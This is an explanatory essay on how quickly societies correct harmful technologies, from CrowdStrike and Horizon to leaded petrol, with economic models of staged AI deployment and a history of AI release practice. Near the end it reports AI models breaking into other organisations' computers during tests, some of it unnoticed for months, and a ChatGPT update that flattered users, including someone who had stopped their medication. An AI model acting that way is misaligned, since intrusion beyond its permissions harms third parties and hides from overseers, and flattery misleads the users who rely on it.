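Security companies could have learned this earlier. In April 2010, a McAfee update mistook part of Windows for a virus, and computers around the world restarted repeatedly. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand. George Kurtz, then McAfee's chief technology officer, later co-founded CrowdStrike and was running it in 2024. The 2010 failure was undeniable, yet fourteen years later CrowdStrike was still sending some updates to everyone at once.

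### Why nobody could deny the crash

| | Horizon | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| First evidence of the fault | Before the 1999 rollout | Within minutes |
| Main halt | Autumn 2013, when Post Office prosecutions ended | 78 minutes after release |
| Public explanation of the fault | A court judgment in 2019 | The company's own analysis, within three weeks |
| Repair | Still under way in 2026 | About 99 per cent within ten days |

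CrowdStrike's customers all saw the same blue error screen on the same morning, so nobody could plausibly blame the staff of any one airline. Horizon's false shortfalls appeared at different branches in different months, and each could pass for a local theft. CrowdStrike's customers also included large companies with lawyers, and Delta sued CrowdStrike within months. Postmasters had to challenge the Post Office, which had taken their income and, in many cases, was prosecuting them.

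CrowdStrike's new precautions would probably not have caught Horizon's errors. A company that releases software to a small group first and watches for crashes will miss a program that keeps running but gives wrong answers. At the first branches to use Horizon, the errors would have looked like carelessness or dishonesty by staff.

For about two years, some branches used Horizon while others still kept the old accounts. The Post Office could have compared how often unexplained shortfalls appeared in each group, and checked whether they became more common at a branch after Horizon arrived. This would have given investigators a reason to doubt that so many postmasters had suddenly started stealing, even though it would not have identified the bugs.

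## What the cases share, and what caution has cost

After evidence of harm appeared, CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to halt its faulty update, while the United States took 31 years to remove lead from petrol. Response times for the other failures fall between these two.

| Case | Feedback delay | Response delay | Decision reversible? | Harm reversible? | Who held the evidence | Staged rollout? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
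| Great Leap Forward | About 1 year | Up to 2 years | Yes | No | The party and its officials | No |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 42 years | 31 years | Yes, but entrenched | Mostly not | Manufacturers, until the 1960s | No |
| CFCs (US) | 44 years | 22 years | Yes, given substitutes | Ozone slowly, cancers not | Universities and public agencies | No |
| Thalidomide (birth defects) | Under 4 years | 5 months | Yes | No | Doctors, each with a few cases | No |
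| Comet | 20 months | 3 months | Yes | No | Investigators, after salvage | No |
| 737 MAX | 17 months | 4½ months | Yes | No | Investigators, Boeing and the FAA | No |
| Chernobyl's reactor type | About 2 years | About 10 years | Repair easy, closure costly | No | Soviet design institutes | No |
| Horizon | None | 14 years | Yes | Money yes, prison no | Post Office and Fujitsu | In form only |
| CrowdStrike | Minutes | 78 minutes | Yes | Mostly | Every customer | No |

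Some of these delays depend on what counts as the first evidence. For lead, the first evidence here is Patterson's 1965 paper rather than Henderson's 1925 speech. For Chernobyl, the feedback delay runs from the start of the first reactor of that type, near Leningrad, to that reactor's accident in 1975.

Nobody in these cases released a technology to a small group and widened its use only after examining the results. The Post Office installed Horizon in one branch after another but made little use of what the early branches reported. The cases therefore cannot show how well staged rollouts work.

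### Three explanations for slow correction

If slow feedback were the main obstacle, people would correct a failure soon after the evidence appeared. Leaded petrol and CFCs partly fit this pattern, since more than half of the total delay in each case passed before anyone had good evidence. Horizon fits it worst, because some Fujitsu staff knew about the false shortfalls before the rollout, yet the prosecutions went on for fourteen years.

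Irreversibility explains how much damage was done better than it explains how long the response took. In nearly every case, somebody could have stopped the deployment with bearable losses. Irreversibility explains delay worst in the case of thalidomide, because nobody could repair the children's limbs, yet Grünenthal withdrew the drug within twelve days of Lenz's telephone call. But entrenchment did slow the response to leaded petrol, and the Soviet Union could not easily do without its reactors.

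The length of the response matches most closely with who controlled the evidence. In the Great Leap Forward, leaded petrol, the Soviet reactors and Horizon, those responsible for the deployment also held most of the evidence, and the response took between two and 31 years. In four of the other five cases it took less than six months. The exception is CFCs, where scientists published their evidence openly but production continued for 22 years. Much of that time went on negotiations and on developing substitutes, and the United States had banned most CFC sprays after four years.

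Nine hand-picked cases cannot settle the question, and the explanations overlap. For example, Kehoe's laboratory dominated research on lead for so long partly because the harm was too gradual for parents or doctors to notice.

### Do organisations learn from failure?

Larger studies have looked for learning across whole industries. *Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, estimated how an organisation's record of rocket launches affected its chance of a later failure. The study covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later, while past successes did little to reduce the risk.

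Madsen and Desai also estimated how fast lessons fade. After a year, organisations kept 89 per cent of what they had learned from failures but only 34 per cent of what they had learned from successes. If knowledge fades at a constant rate, organisations lose half of what they learned from a failure in about six years, and half of what they learned from a success in about eight months. Madsen and Desai inferred these figures from launch results and did not test what engineers remembered.

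Organisations learned little from near misses. In 2002 a piece of foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster, but the mission succeeded and NASA hardly investigated. A few months later, foam struck Columbia, and the shuttle broke up with seven people on board. Investigators then recommended 29 changes. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) reports Desai's advice that organisations study small failures instead of waiting for big ones.

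Other industries may learn differently. *The Impact of Failure and Success Experience on Drug Development* (Garzón‐Vico, Rosier and colleagues, 2019) found that past successes helped drug companies more than past failures did, and that among failures, only those late in development helped.

Airlines seem to learn more when their accidents have varied causes. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents at 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 types and measured how varied each airline's recent causes had been. The average airline had about four accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, and a one-standard-deviation increase in variety was associated with about 1.7 fewer.

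One airline executive described two accidents that happened within a year. In the first, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane, and in the other, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on the engines. Because the accidents looked unrelated, the airline looked for a common cause and found that it had been pressing its staff too hard to leave on time. If both accidents had involved de-icing, it might simply have blamed the pilots.

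Airlines' lessons also appear to fade. Haunschild and Sullivan's model fitted best when it included only events from the previous three years and weighted the older ones less, although the main results changed little with other periods.

The usual statistical method in such studies has a serious weakness. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, applied it to randomly generated successes and failures, with no learning involved, and still found strong signs of learning. Suppose someone groups a company's launches by how many failures came before each one. Every group except perhaps the last is a run of successes ending in a failure, because that failure starts the next group. In each completed group, the launch that fails is therefore always the one with the most successes before it. As a result, the method tends to find that successes make failure more likely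 and that failures make it less likely, even if the odds never change.

Bennett and Snyder list both the rocket study and the airline study among those that used similar methods, though they don't claim to have refuted either. The rocket study looks more vulnerable to their criticism because it counted all past successes and failures, whereas the airline study counted only recent events and its main result concerns the variety of causes. When Bennett and Snyder applied a more reliable method to about 112,000 American liver transplants, they found little evidence of learning. A death within a day of surgery did not make the next patient at the same centre safer, and may even have been associated with a higher risk.

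### Why a list of disasters cannot show how often caution pays

In most of the nine cases, somebody gave a warning that others ignored. Historians rarely write about warnings that came to nothing, so these cases alone don't show whether people should generally act on such warnings.

Suppose companies launch 1,000 products, ten of which are dangerous, and people warn about nine of the dangerous ones and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. A government that acted on every warning would stop 108 products, 99 of them needlessly. A historian who studied only the disasters would find the warnings impressive, because the false ones would not appear in the sample.

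That policy might still be right. The economist Talbot Page, whose work a National Academies volume discusses, argued in 1978 that the decision depends on how harmful and how likely each kind of mistake is. If *p* is the chance that a warning is correct, *H* the harm from ignoring a correct warning and *C* the harm from acting on a false one, a government should act when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. In the example, *p* is one in twelve, so the government should act if a missed danger does more than eleven times as much harm as a needless ban.

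Some missed dangers would easily pass that test. The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations estimate that restrictions on CFCs avoid 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, a harm that would outweigh the harm done by a great many needless bans on spray cans.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency faced the problem of selection when it published a collection of ignored warnings in 2001. Its editors invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution but received no suitable examples. The second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), therefore includes a search for such cases.

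*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, examines 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the risk did not exist. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that regulators had never acted on, or cases with other risks to consider. They accepted four as false alarms: labels warning that the sweetener saccharin might cause cancer, limits on irradiating food, extra maize planting in 1971 against a crop disease, and the American vaccination campaign against swine flu.

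The swine flu campaign began after a new strain infected twelve soldiers in New Jersey in January 1976 and one of them died. The strain resembled the flu that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, and about 40 million people got the vaccine before the campaign ended. The epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths.

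One member of the government's advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. Officials thought distributing it would then take too long, because in 1957 an epidemic had arrived when only a quarter of the doses had been used. Waiting for evidence might have left too little time to respond.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their method makes false alarms hard to find. Confirming one requires evidence that the suspected hazard is harmless, and such evidence seldom satisfies everyone. They note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. They also left out the scare about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because no government had restricted the vaccine, even though many British parents stopped having their children vaccinated.

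The original study behind the chapter was Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed its attempt to count false alarms but complained that its criteria were questionable and that it counted many highly uncertain risks as "real". Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

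The study does not count a rule as a false alarm if the risk was real but the remedy did more harm than good. So even if it sorted all 88 cases correctly, its finding that only four were false alarms is weak evidence of how often caution is worthwhile.

### Deaths and losses from delay

The economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) tried to measure the cost of caution under the American drug law passed after the thalidomide disaster. Companies introduced more than 40 drugs with new active ingredients a year between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used earlier trends in the drug market to predict how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole fall to it. He found little evidence that the law had kept many useless drugs off the market, and estimated that it cost patients as much as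 a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their medicines.

Later researchers thought he had blamed the law for too much of the fall in new drugs, which had started before 1962 and happened in other countries too. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. On those figures, American regulation may have doubled the research cost of a new drug, but something else was also making drugs harder to find.

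Regulators can sometimes reduce the delay without accepting weaker evidence. From 1992, American drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the quicker approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 life-years. Drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000 life-years.

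Caution about one danger can also increase another. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, Germany quickly closed about half of its nuclear capacity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimated how each power station would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal had replaced much of the lost electricity, and they calculated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. They put the total cost to society at about $12 billion a year, far more than even high estimates of the savings from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste. The version published in 2022 lowered the estimate to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

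Nobody can identify these victims or most of the people predicted to die from Chernobyl's fallout, so it would be inconsistent to count one group and dismiss the other. The exact German figure is uncertain. Hansen and Tickner's method would not count the closures as a false alarm, because reactor accidents do happen.

### Wildavsky's case for allowing trials

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general argument against caution in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He objected to the rule that nobody should try anything new until they have shown it to be safe. People discover what is dangerous largely by trying things, so a government that forbids the trial keeps them from learning things that would have made them safer. The ban may also leave an older danger in place. For example, a regulator who looks only at the few people a vaccine injures will ban it, and the disease will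 kill many more.

Wildavsky thought societies usually do better by building up money, skills and general knowledge, which help against any danger, than by spending heavily to prevent particular disasters that may never happen. He called the first approach resilience. He accepted prevention where people can predict a danger with confidence and know what to do about it.

The history of flying supports Wildavsky, since no amount of study in 1910 could have replaced the experience of the following century. Leaded petrol fits his argument less well, because Americans burned it for forty years and learned little about its harm to the public. A trial produces knowledge only if somebody measures the results and has something to compare them with. His argument also works best when mistakes are small and scattered, so that people can correct one before it becomes a disaster.

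### Perrow's systems in which accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small mistakes grow into large failures in some systems. He developed the idea after studying Three Mile Island, and concluded that a system is dangerous when it is both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one failure quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack for anyone to step in. A nuclear reactor has both properties, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a mistake in one department rarely spreads to the others.

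Perrow called accidents in such systems normal, even if rare, because they follow from the design. Better engineering cannot prevent them all, because each new alarm or backup valve adds another part that may interact with the others. Better management also has limits, because operators need freedom to improvise when something unexpected happens, but a system that moves so fast needs strict, well-rehearsed procedures.

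Perrow wanted to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons, whose worst accidents he thought intolerable, but to keep and improve aircraft and chemical plants.

Other researchers think organisations can do much better than Perrow expected. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) contrasts Perrow's view with high reliability theory, whose supporters cite aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where well-trained crews do complex, dangerous work with few serious accidents. Cooke adds that many disasters, including Chernobyl, happened because organisations ignored warning signs. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because a long safe record may just mean that a rare accident has not happened yet.

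Some accidents are unavoidable for the simpler reason that nobody can check every assumption before an aircraft flies. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines the 1988 flight on which part of the cabin roof tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737. Engineers' beliefs about how cracks would spread in an ageing fuselage were reasonable but wrong. The Comet's designers made a similar mistake about metal fatigue. Once an accident exposes a false assumption, engineers can correct it across the whole fleet. Wildavsky's approach suits accidents like these, even though people die in the first one. It doesn't suit a system whose first serious accident would be intolerable, which is how Perrow saw nuclear power.

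## When to learn by deploying and when to wait: the economic models

Economists have tried to work out when Wildavsky's case for trying new technologies holds. They compare what a decision-maker gains and loses by waiting. Since 2023, several have applied this comparison to AI. They disagree about whether to speed up or slow down, largely because they assume different things about how people discover that a technology is harmful.

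### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher in the United States, and Claude Henry in France, independently showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is too favourable to irreversible actions, because it leaves out the value of being able to decide later with better information. Economists call this option value.

Suppose a government is considering damming a wild valley. A survey due next year is equally likely to show that the dam would bring a gain of 60 or a loss of 40. Building now is worth 10 on average. Waiting for the survey is worth 30 on average, because the government then builds only if the survey shows a gain. Waiting is therefore better as long as the delay reduces that value by less than 20, even for a government that doesn't mind taking risks.

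The government would have no such reason to wait if it could cheaply remove the dam and restore the valley, if no survey result would change its decision, or if it could survey the valley only after building the dam. Surveyors can study a valley before anyone builds there, but much of the evidence about a new drug or AI system comes from people using it.

### Gans: harm that shows only in use

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, assumes in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that people discover harm only through use (learning by doing). His model has a planner who weighs everyone's benefits and losses over two periods. In the first period she chooses *x*, the share of possible users who get the technology. Full use brings a benefit *b* in each period and, if the technology is harmful, also does damage *d*, which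 is larger than *b*. She initially believes that it is harmful with probability *µ*. If it is, she finds out before the second period with probability *x*, so giving it to 30 per cent of users means a 30 per cent chance of discovering the harm. She values the second period at *δ* times the first.

Take *b* = 1, *d* = 4, *δ* = 0.9 and *µ* = 0.2, and suppose first that she can withdraw the technology. If everyone uses it, the first period is worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2 on average. She then knows for certain whether it is harmful, so in the second period she keeps it if it is safe, which has a probability of 0.8, and otherwise withdraws it. The total is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.92. If nobody uses it in the first period, she learns nothing, and the total is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. Partial adoption falls in between, so full adoption is best.

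At *µ* = 0.35, the planner expects to lose 0.4 in the first period, but the second is worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585. The information is worth more than the loss, so full adoption comes out ahead by 0.185. Setting the total to zero shows that full adoption is best whenever *µ* is below (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*), or about 0.39. Gans's 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in place of the plus sign in the denominator, which would wrongly raise this limit to 0.61.

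Now suppose that people who adopt the technology in the first period cannot give it up. As long as the planner would extend it to everyone after hearing no bad news, the total is:

(*x* + *δ*)(*b* − *µd*) + *δµ*(*d* − *b*)*x*(1 − *x*)

The first part is what she would expect if she could learn nothing, and the second is the value of learning. With probability *µ* the technology is harmful, and with probability *x* she finds out and can spare the remaining 1 − *x* of users a net loss of *d* − *b*. The value of learning is zero when nobody has adopted the technology, because she has no evidence, and when everyone has, because there is nobody left to spare. It is greatest when half have adopted it.

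The total is highest when *x* = 1/2 + (*b* − *µd*) / (2*δµ*(*d* − *b*)). At *µ* = 0.2, this is 0.5 + 0.2/1.08, or about 69 per cent. The total is then 0.43, compared with 0.38 for full adoption. The formula printed in the manuscript gives 94 per cent, which produces a lower total. At *µ* = 0.35, every level of adoption loses money on average, so the planner's best choice is not to adopt at all.

The table shows the best first-period adoption for several values of *µ*, calculated from Gans's payoffs.

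| Probability of harm | If adoption is reversible | If it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 69% |
| 0.28 | 100% | 42% |
| 0.35 | 100% | None |
| 0.45 | None | None |

A planner who could not learn would adopt fully when *µ* was below 0.25 and not at all when it was above 0.25. So when adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes an optimistic planner more cautious (as at *µ* = 0.20) and can make a mildly pessimistic one bolder (as at *µ* = 0.28).

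*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, explains that the case for pausing AI deployment depends on learning something during the pause. Gans doubts that researchers could learn enough about misinformation, disruption to schools or lost jobs without letting people use the technology. A laboratory study may show how one pupil uses a chatbot, but it can't easily show how schools and pupils will adapt to each other over several years.

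Leaded petrol is a problem for his assumption that wider use makes harm easier to find. It was used so widely that researchers had no unexposed people for comparison.

Gans also assumes that the chance of discovering a harm depends on the share of potential users who have the product, whereas in a drug trial it depends on the number of participants. A trial with 1 per cent of a product's 100 million potential users would include a million people. In the model, it would have a 1 per cent chance of revealing harm, but in practice it would almost certainly include cases of an injury that affects one person in 10,000, though someone would still have to notice them and identify the cause. Small trials can therefore be far more useful than the model implies, at least for harms to individuals. Gans seems to agree, since *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024) recommends small experiments instead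 of a pause.

He also suggests funding research into several AI designs, so that people can switch if the dominant one proves harmful. Collingridge similarly advised keeping options open.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: harm that shows with time

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume the opposite, that society learns at the same speed however many people use the technology (learning by waiting). In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster, and some sectors that adopted it will then be unable to go back. For instance, a school system that has reorganised itself around chatbots may find it impossible to remove them.

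A planner should let a sector adopt the new technology when the following condition holds. Here *D* stands for damage, to avoid confusion with Gans's *δ*.

*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *µλη* × [*Q*ₒ / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*D* − *α*)*Q*ₙ / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

- *αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ is the extra output the sector gets now. *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ measure the quality of the new and old technologies, and *α* measures how well the new one suits the sector.
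- *µλη* is the yearly risk that a disaster arrives and traps the sector. *µ* is the probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the rate at which it would arrive, and *η* is the probability that the sector can't switch back.
- *Q*ₒ / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ) is the present value of everything the old technology would have produced from then on, which a trapped sector loses. Dividing a yearly amount by the discount rate *ρ* minus its growth rate *g*ₒ gives the value today of a stream that grows for ever.
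- (*D* − *α*)*Q*ₙ / (*ρ* − *g*ₙ) is the present value of the damage a trapped sector goes on doing, minus what it produces. The damage is proportional to *Q*ₙ, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the condition with a 20 per cent initial probability of disaster. If a disaster is coming, it takes twenty years on average to arrive and traps half the sectors using the technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, the discount rate is 4 per cent, and the two technologies start out equally good. With these numbers, the condition gives the following adoption, provided no disaster has happened.

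| Years | Probability of disaster | Best adoption if the new technology improves 2.6% a year | Best adoption if it improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up because the damage a planner can tolerate is roughly inversely proportional to *µ*, the probability of disaster. When *µ* falls from 20 to 19 per cent, she can accept only slightly more dangerous uses, but when it falls from 2 to 1 per cent, she can accept uses about twice as dangerous. Adoption also speeds up because the new technology's lead over the old one grows.

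In the table, the faster-improving technology has a small lead at twenty years, but after that the planner adopts it more slowly. One reason is that its damage also grows faster. The last term of the condition multiplies a year's net harm by 71 if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and by 500 if it improves by 3.8 per cent. The other reason is that most of its benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay gives up relatively little.

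This surprising result depends on harm growing as the technology improves. If damage stays constant, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024), faster improvement justifies faster adoption. The same is true if the damage is smaller than the technology's output. They argue that growing damage is the more natural assumption for many feared dangers of AI, which seems reasonable for cyber attacks or disinformation. But the figure of 500 also assumes that a trapped sector stays trapped for ever and that nobody finds a way to reduce the harm.

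The assumption about learning is harder to accept. In the slower case, the estimated probability of disaster falls from 20 to 9 per cent over about eighteen years in which no sector adopts the technology. The evidence for this would have to come from laboratory research or from other countries' experience, which is how Americans learned about the harm thalidomide caused. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption may help people learn, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors in future work.

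Their second main finding, which doesn't depend much on how people learn, is that companies adopt the technology too early, and may adopt it in the wrong order, because they bear only part of the damage they cause. For example, a social media platform can profit from spreading disinformation even when this is disastrous for a democracy. A single tax on all sectors would slow adoption but couldn't correct the order. A government could correct it by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and letting companies in other sectors choose freely.

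### Koh and Sanguanmoo: a speed limit that follows the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning. In each period, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back later. Evidence comes from wider use, the passage of time, or both together, as when a side effect appears only in people who started using a product years ago. The company wants to expand more than society would like, because it bears less of the harm or gets more of the benefit. The regulator doesn't know exactly how strong this bias is, or what the company may have learned privately.

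They recommend that the regulator cap how much the company can scale up in each period and revise the cap as evidence arrives. She sets it by working out what she would do if she controlled the technology herself and had only her own information. For example, she might allow a million users this month and three million next month if nothing bad has appeared. Otherwise, she would hold the number at one million. The company can do as it likes below the cap, without paying a tax.

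Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy guarantees society a better worst-case result than the cap. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, she can't do better than follow her own plan, so no policy can guarantee more than that plan is worth. The cap guarantees at least that much. If the company grows as fast as the cap allows, it carries out her plan exactly. If it grows more slowly, it has probably found a fault or wants to wait for more evidence. Since the company is keener to expand than society is, a reason good enough to slow it down is good enough for society too.

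A policy with a worst-case guarantee may not give the best average result. It makes a company wait even when the company has good private evidence that its product is safe, so another policy might do better if such companies are common.

The speed limit is also time-consistent, meaning the regulator would still want to follow it later, whatever happens in the meantime. Many policies are not. For example, a regulator may threaten to ban a product permanently if the company breaks a rule, but once millions of people rely on the product, she may prefer to let it stay. A company that expects this can ignore the threat. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, if there is a finite number of possible scales, the speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that gives the best guarantee. A government that cannot bind its successors could therefore still use it. But their proof assumes that the regulator's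 goals stay the same. As a technology becomes entrenched, the industry gains money and allies and may persuade her to raise the cap regardless of the evidence.

Slowing down also gives people time to reduce the danger, for example through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave this out of their main model, but say their results still hold if harms are at least as hard to fix at a large scale as at a small one.

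Although Koh and Sanguanmoo favour speed limits, they criticise the best-known call for a pause. In March 2023 an open letter published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that with hindsight this "seems premature", because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They wrote this in June 2026, before AI companies paused some of their own training that summer. Three years without serious harm is some evidence for their view, but little evidence about harms that take longer to appear. A precaution can also be reasonable even if the danger never materialises.

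### Who sees the evidence

In the models by Gans and by Acemoglu and Lensman, the planner sees the evidence as soon as it exists. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of the evidence about Horizon, so the courts that convicted postmasters did not see it right away.

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) find that a tax equal to the expected harm fails to produce the best outcome when the regulator can't observe what developers believe about the risks of their own systems. They propose that the regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a limited test, and then, after a test, decide whether to release or withdraw the system.

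A speed limit handles part of this problem, since the regulator can set it without knowing what the company knows. But she still needs reliable information of her own. A regulator who relied on Kehoe's laboratory for evidence about leaded petrol would have kept raising the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee doesn't cover a company that can shape what the regulator sees, so a speed limit would also need independent testing.

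### When silence is good news

In all three models, a planner can grow more confident when no harm appears. How much more confident she should be depends on how likely the harm was to have appeared by that point. If a harmful product had a 90 per cent chance of causing visible harm by then, seeing none should lower a 20 per cent suspicion to about 2 per cent. If the chance was only 10 per cent, seeing none should lower it to about 18 per cent.

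Acemoglu and Lensman assume that if a disaster is coming, its chance of arriving is the same each year until it does, so even the first year without one is reassuring. For a cancer that takes twenty years to develop, nineteen years without cases would be almost no evidence of safety. A planner who suspected such a harm should keep adoption low for much longer, or look for earlier signs of damage, such as changes in cells.

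### Small trials and rivals outside the rule

Small-scale use can teach people about large-scale use only if the harm is the same kind at both scales. In Gans's model, the damage per user never changes. A hospital that tries new security software can find out whether it crashes computers, but not what happens when every hospital in the city loses its computers at once. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in a short test but changes how people behave once it is widespread. A regulator could still expand such a product's use in steps, but each step might reveal a danger that the previous one could not.

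The models also leave out rivals beyond the regulator's control. If one country slows down while another continues, the cautious country loses some benefits but can learn from the other's mistakes. This worked with thalidomide because tablets sold in West Germany could not injure children in the United States. It would not have worked with CFCs, which damage the ozone layer wherever people release them. For harms that cross borders, a national limit on the pace of deployment protects people only partly unless other countries join. This is partly why the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A company that expects to lose customers to a foreign rival will also find delay more costly than these models suggest.

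### When the possible harm is extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman measure damage in lost output, so enough extra production can always make up for it. That may not hold in a model by the economist Charles Jones. As Acemoglu and Lensman describe it, the model assumes that AI raises economic growth but has a small probability of causing human extinction. Whether people should use AI then depends crucially on how averse they are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much extra consumption can improve their lives.

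The limit matters because it caps the risk of extinction people should accept. Suppose, using invented numbers, that life at today's income is worth 6 points and extinction is worth none. If each doubling of income adds one point, an eightfold rise brings life to 9 points, and people should accept up to a one in three chance of extinction to get it. A 64-fold rise would justify a one in two chance. But if extra income can never add more than one point in total, they should never accept a chance above one in seven, however rich AI might make them. Economists can't easily settle which assumption is closer to the truth, because nobody has lived at 64 times today's income.

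Jones's model doesn't include learning about the risk over time. Investigators can correct the rest of a fleet after a first crash, but nobody would be left to correct anything after extinction. Some researchers think the most advanced AI could fail in a way that permits no second try. Waiting or using AI cautiously would help against such a failure only if research or smaller failures could reveal the danger in advance.

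## How AI companies have set the pace of release, 2019 to 2026

AI companies have found many of their models' faults by releasing the models to the public. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment. It releases a model, watches how people use it, corrects the problems that appear, and releases a more capable one. In April 2025, users complained within hours that an updated ChatGPT was flattering them, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In 2026, however, several companies' models broke into other organisations' computers during tests that customers could not see, and some of the break-ins went unnoticed for months.

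### GPT-2 and the case for releasing early

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing with several plausible paragraphs. The company had built four sizes but released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), because it feared that people would use the largest to produce fake news and spam. It released the other three later that year, with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

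OpenAI spent those nine months looking for misuse and working with outside researchers. In a Cornell survey, readers rated the largest model's articles 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest model's. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It also had less to gain by waiting, because two computer scientists from Brown University had published their own copy of the full model in August.

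Each version went to everyone at once and nobody could take it back, so this was not quite a staged rollout. Publishing the smaller models first let OpenAI learn how people misused them before it published the largest, but could not reveal faults that only the largest had.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model on its own servers and let approved customers send it requests, so it could watch for abuse and cut people off. It had worried mostly about political disinformation, but in 2022 it reported that other kinds of abuse, such as advertisements for dubious medical products, had been more common than it expected. This would have been hard to discover without letting people use the model.

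OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the main reason for the practice is that theory cannot predict every problem, so the company has to test its systems in the real world. OpenAI has also argued that frequent small releases give the public and governments time to adjust. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* adds the political argument that the world is safer if many people have powerful AI than if a few companies or governments control it.

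According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have compared this approach to how societies made driving safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws while people kept driving. Driving did become much safer that way, but Collingridge also used the car as his example of entrenchment, and leaded petrol did most of its damage while cars were already in use.

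OpenAI's *Our principles* says the company expects periods when it will have to solve serious safety problems before going further, and OpenAI doesn't claim that releasing models is enough by itself.

### The update that flattered people

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. Within hours, users were posting examples of the model praising foolish business plans and congratulating someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, about three days after the update.

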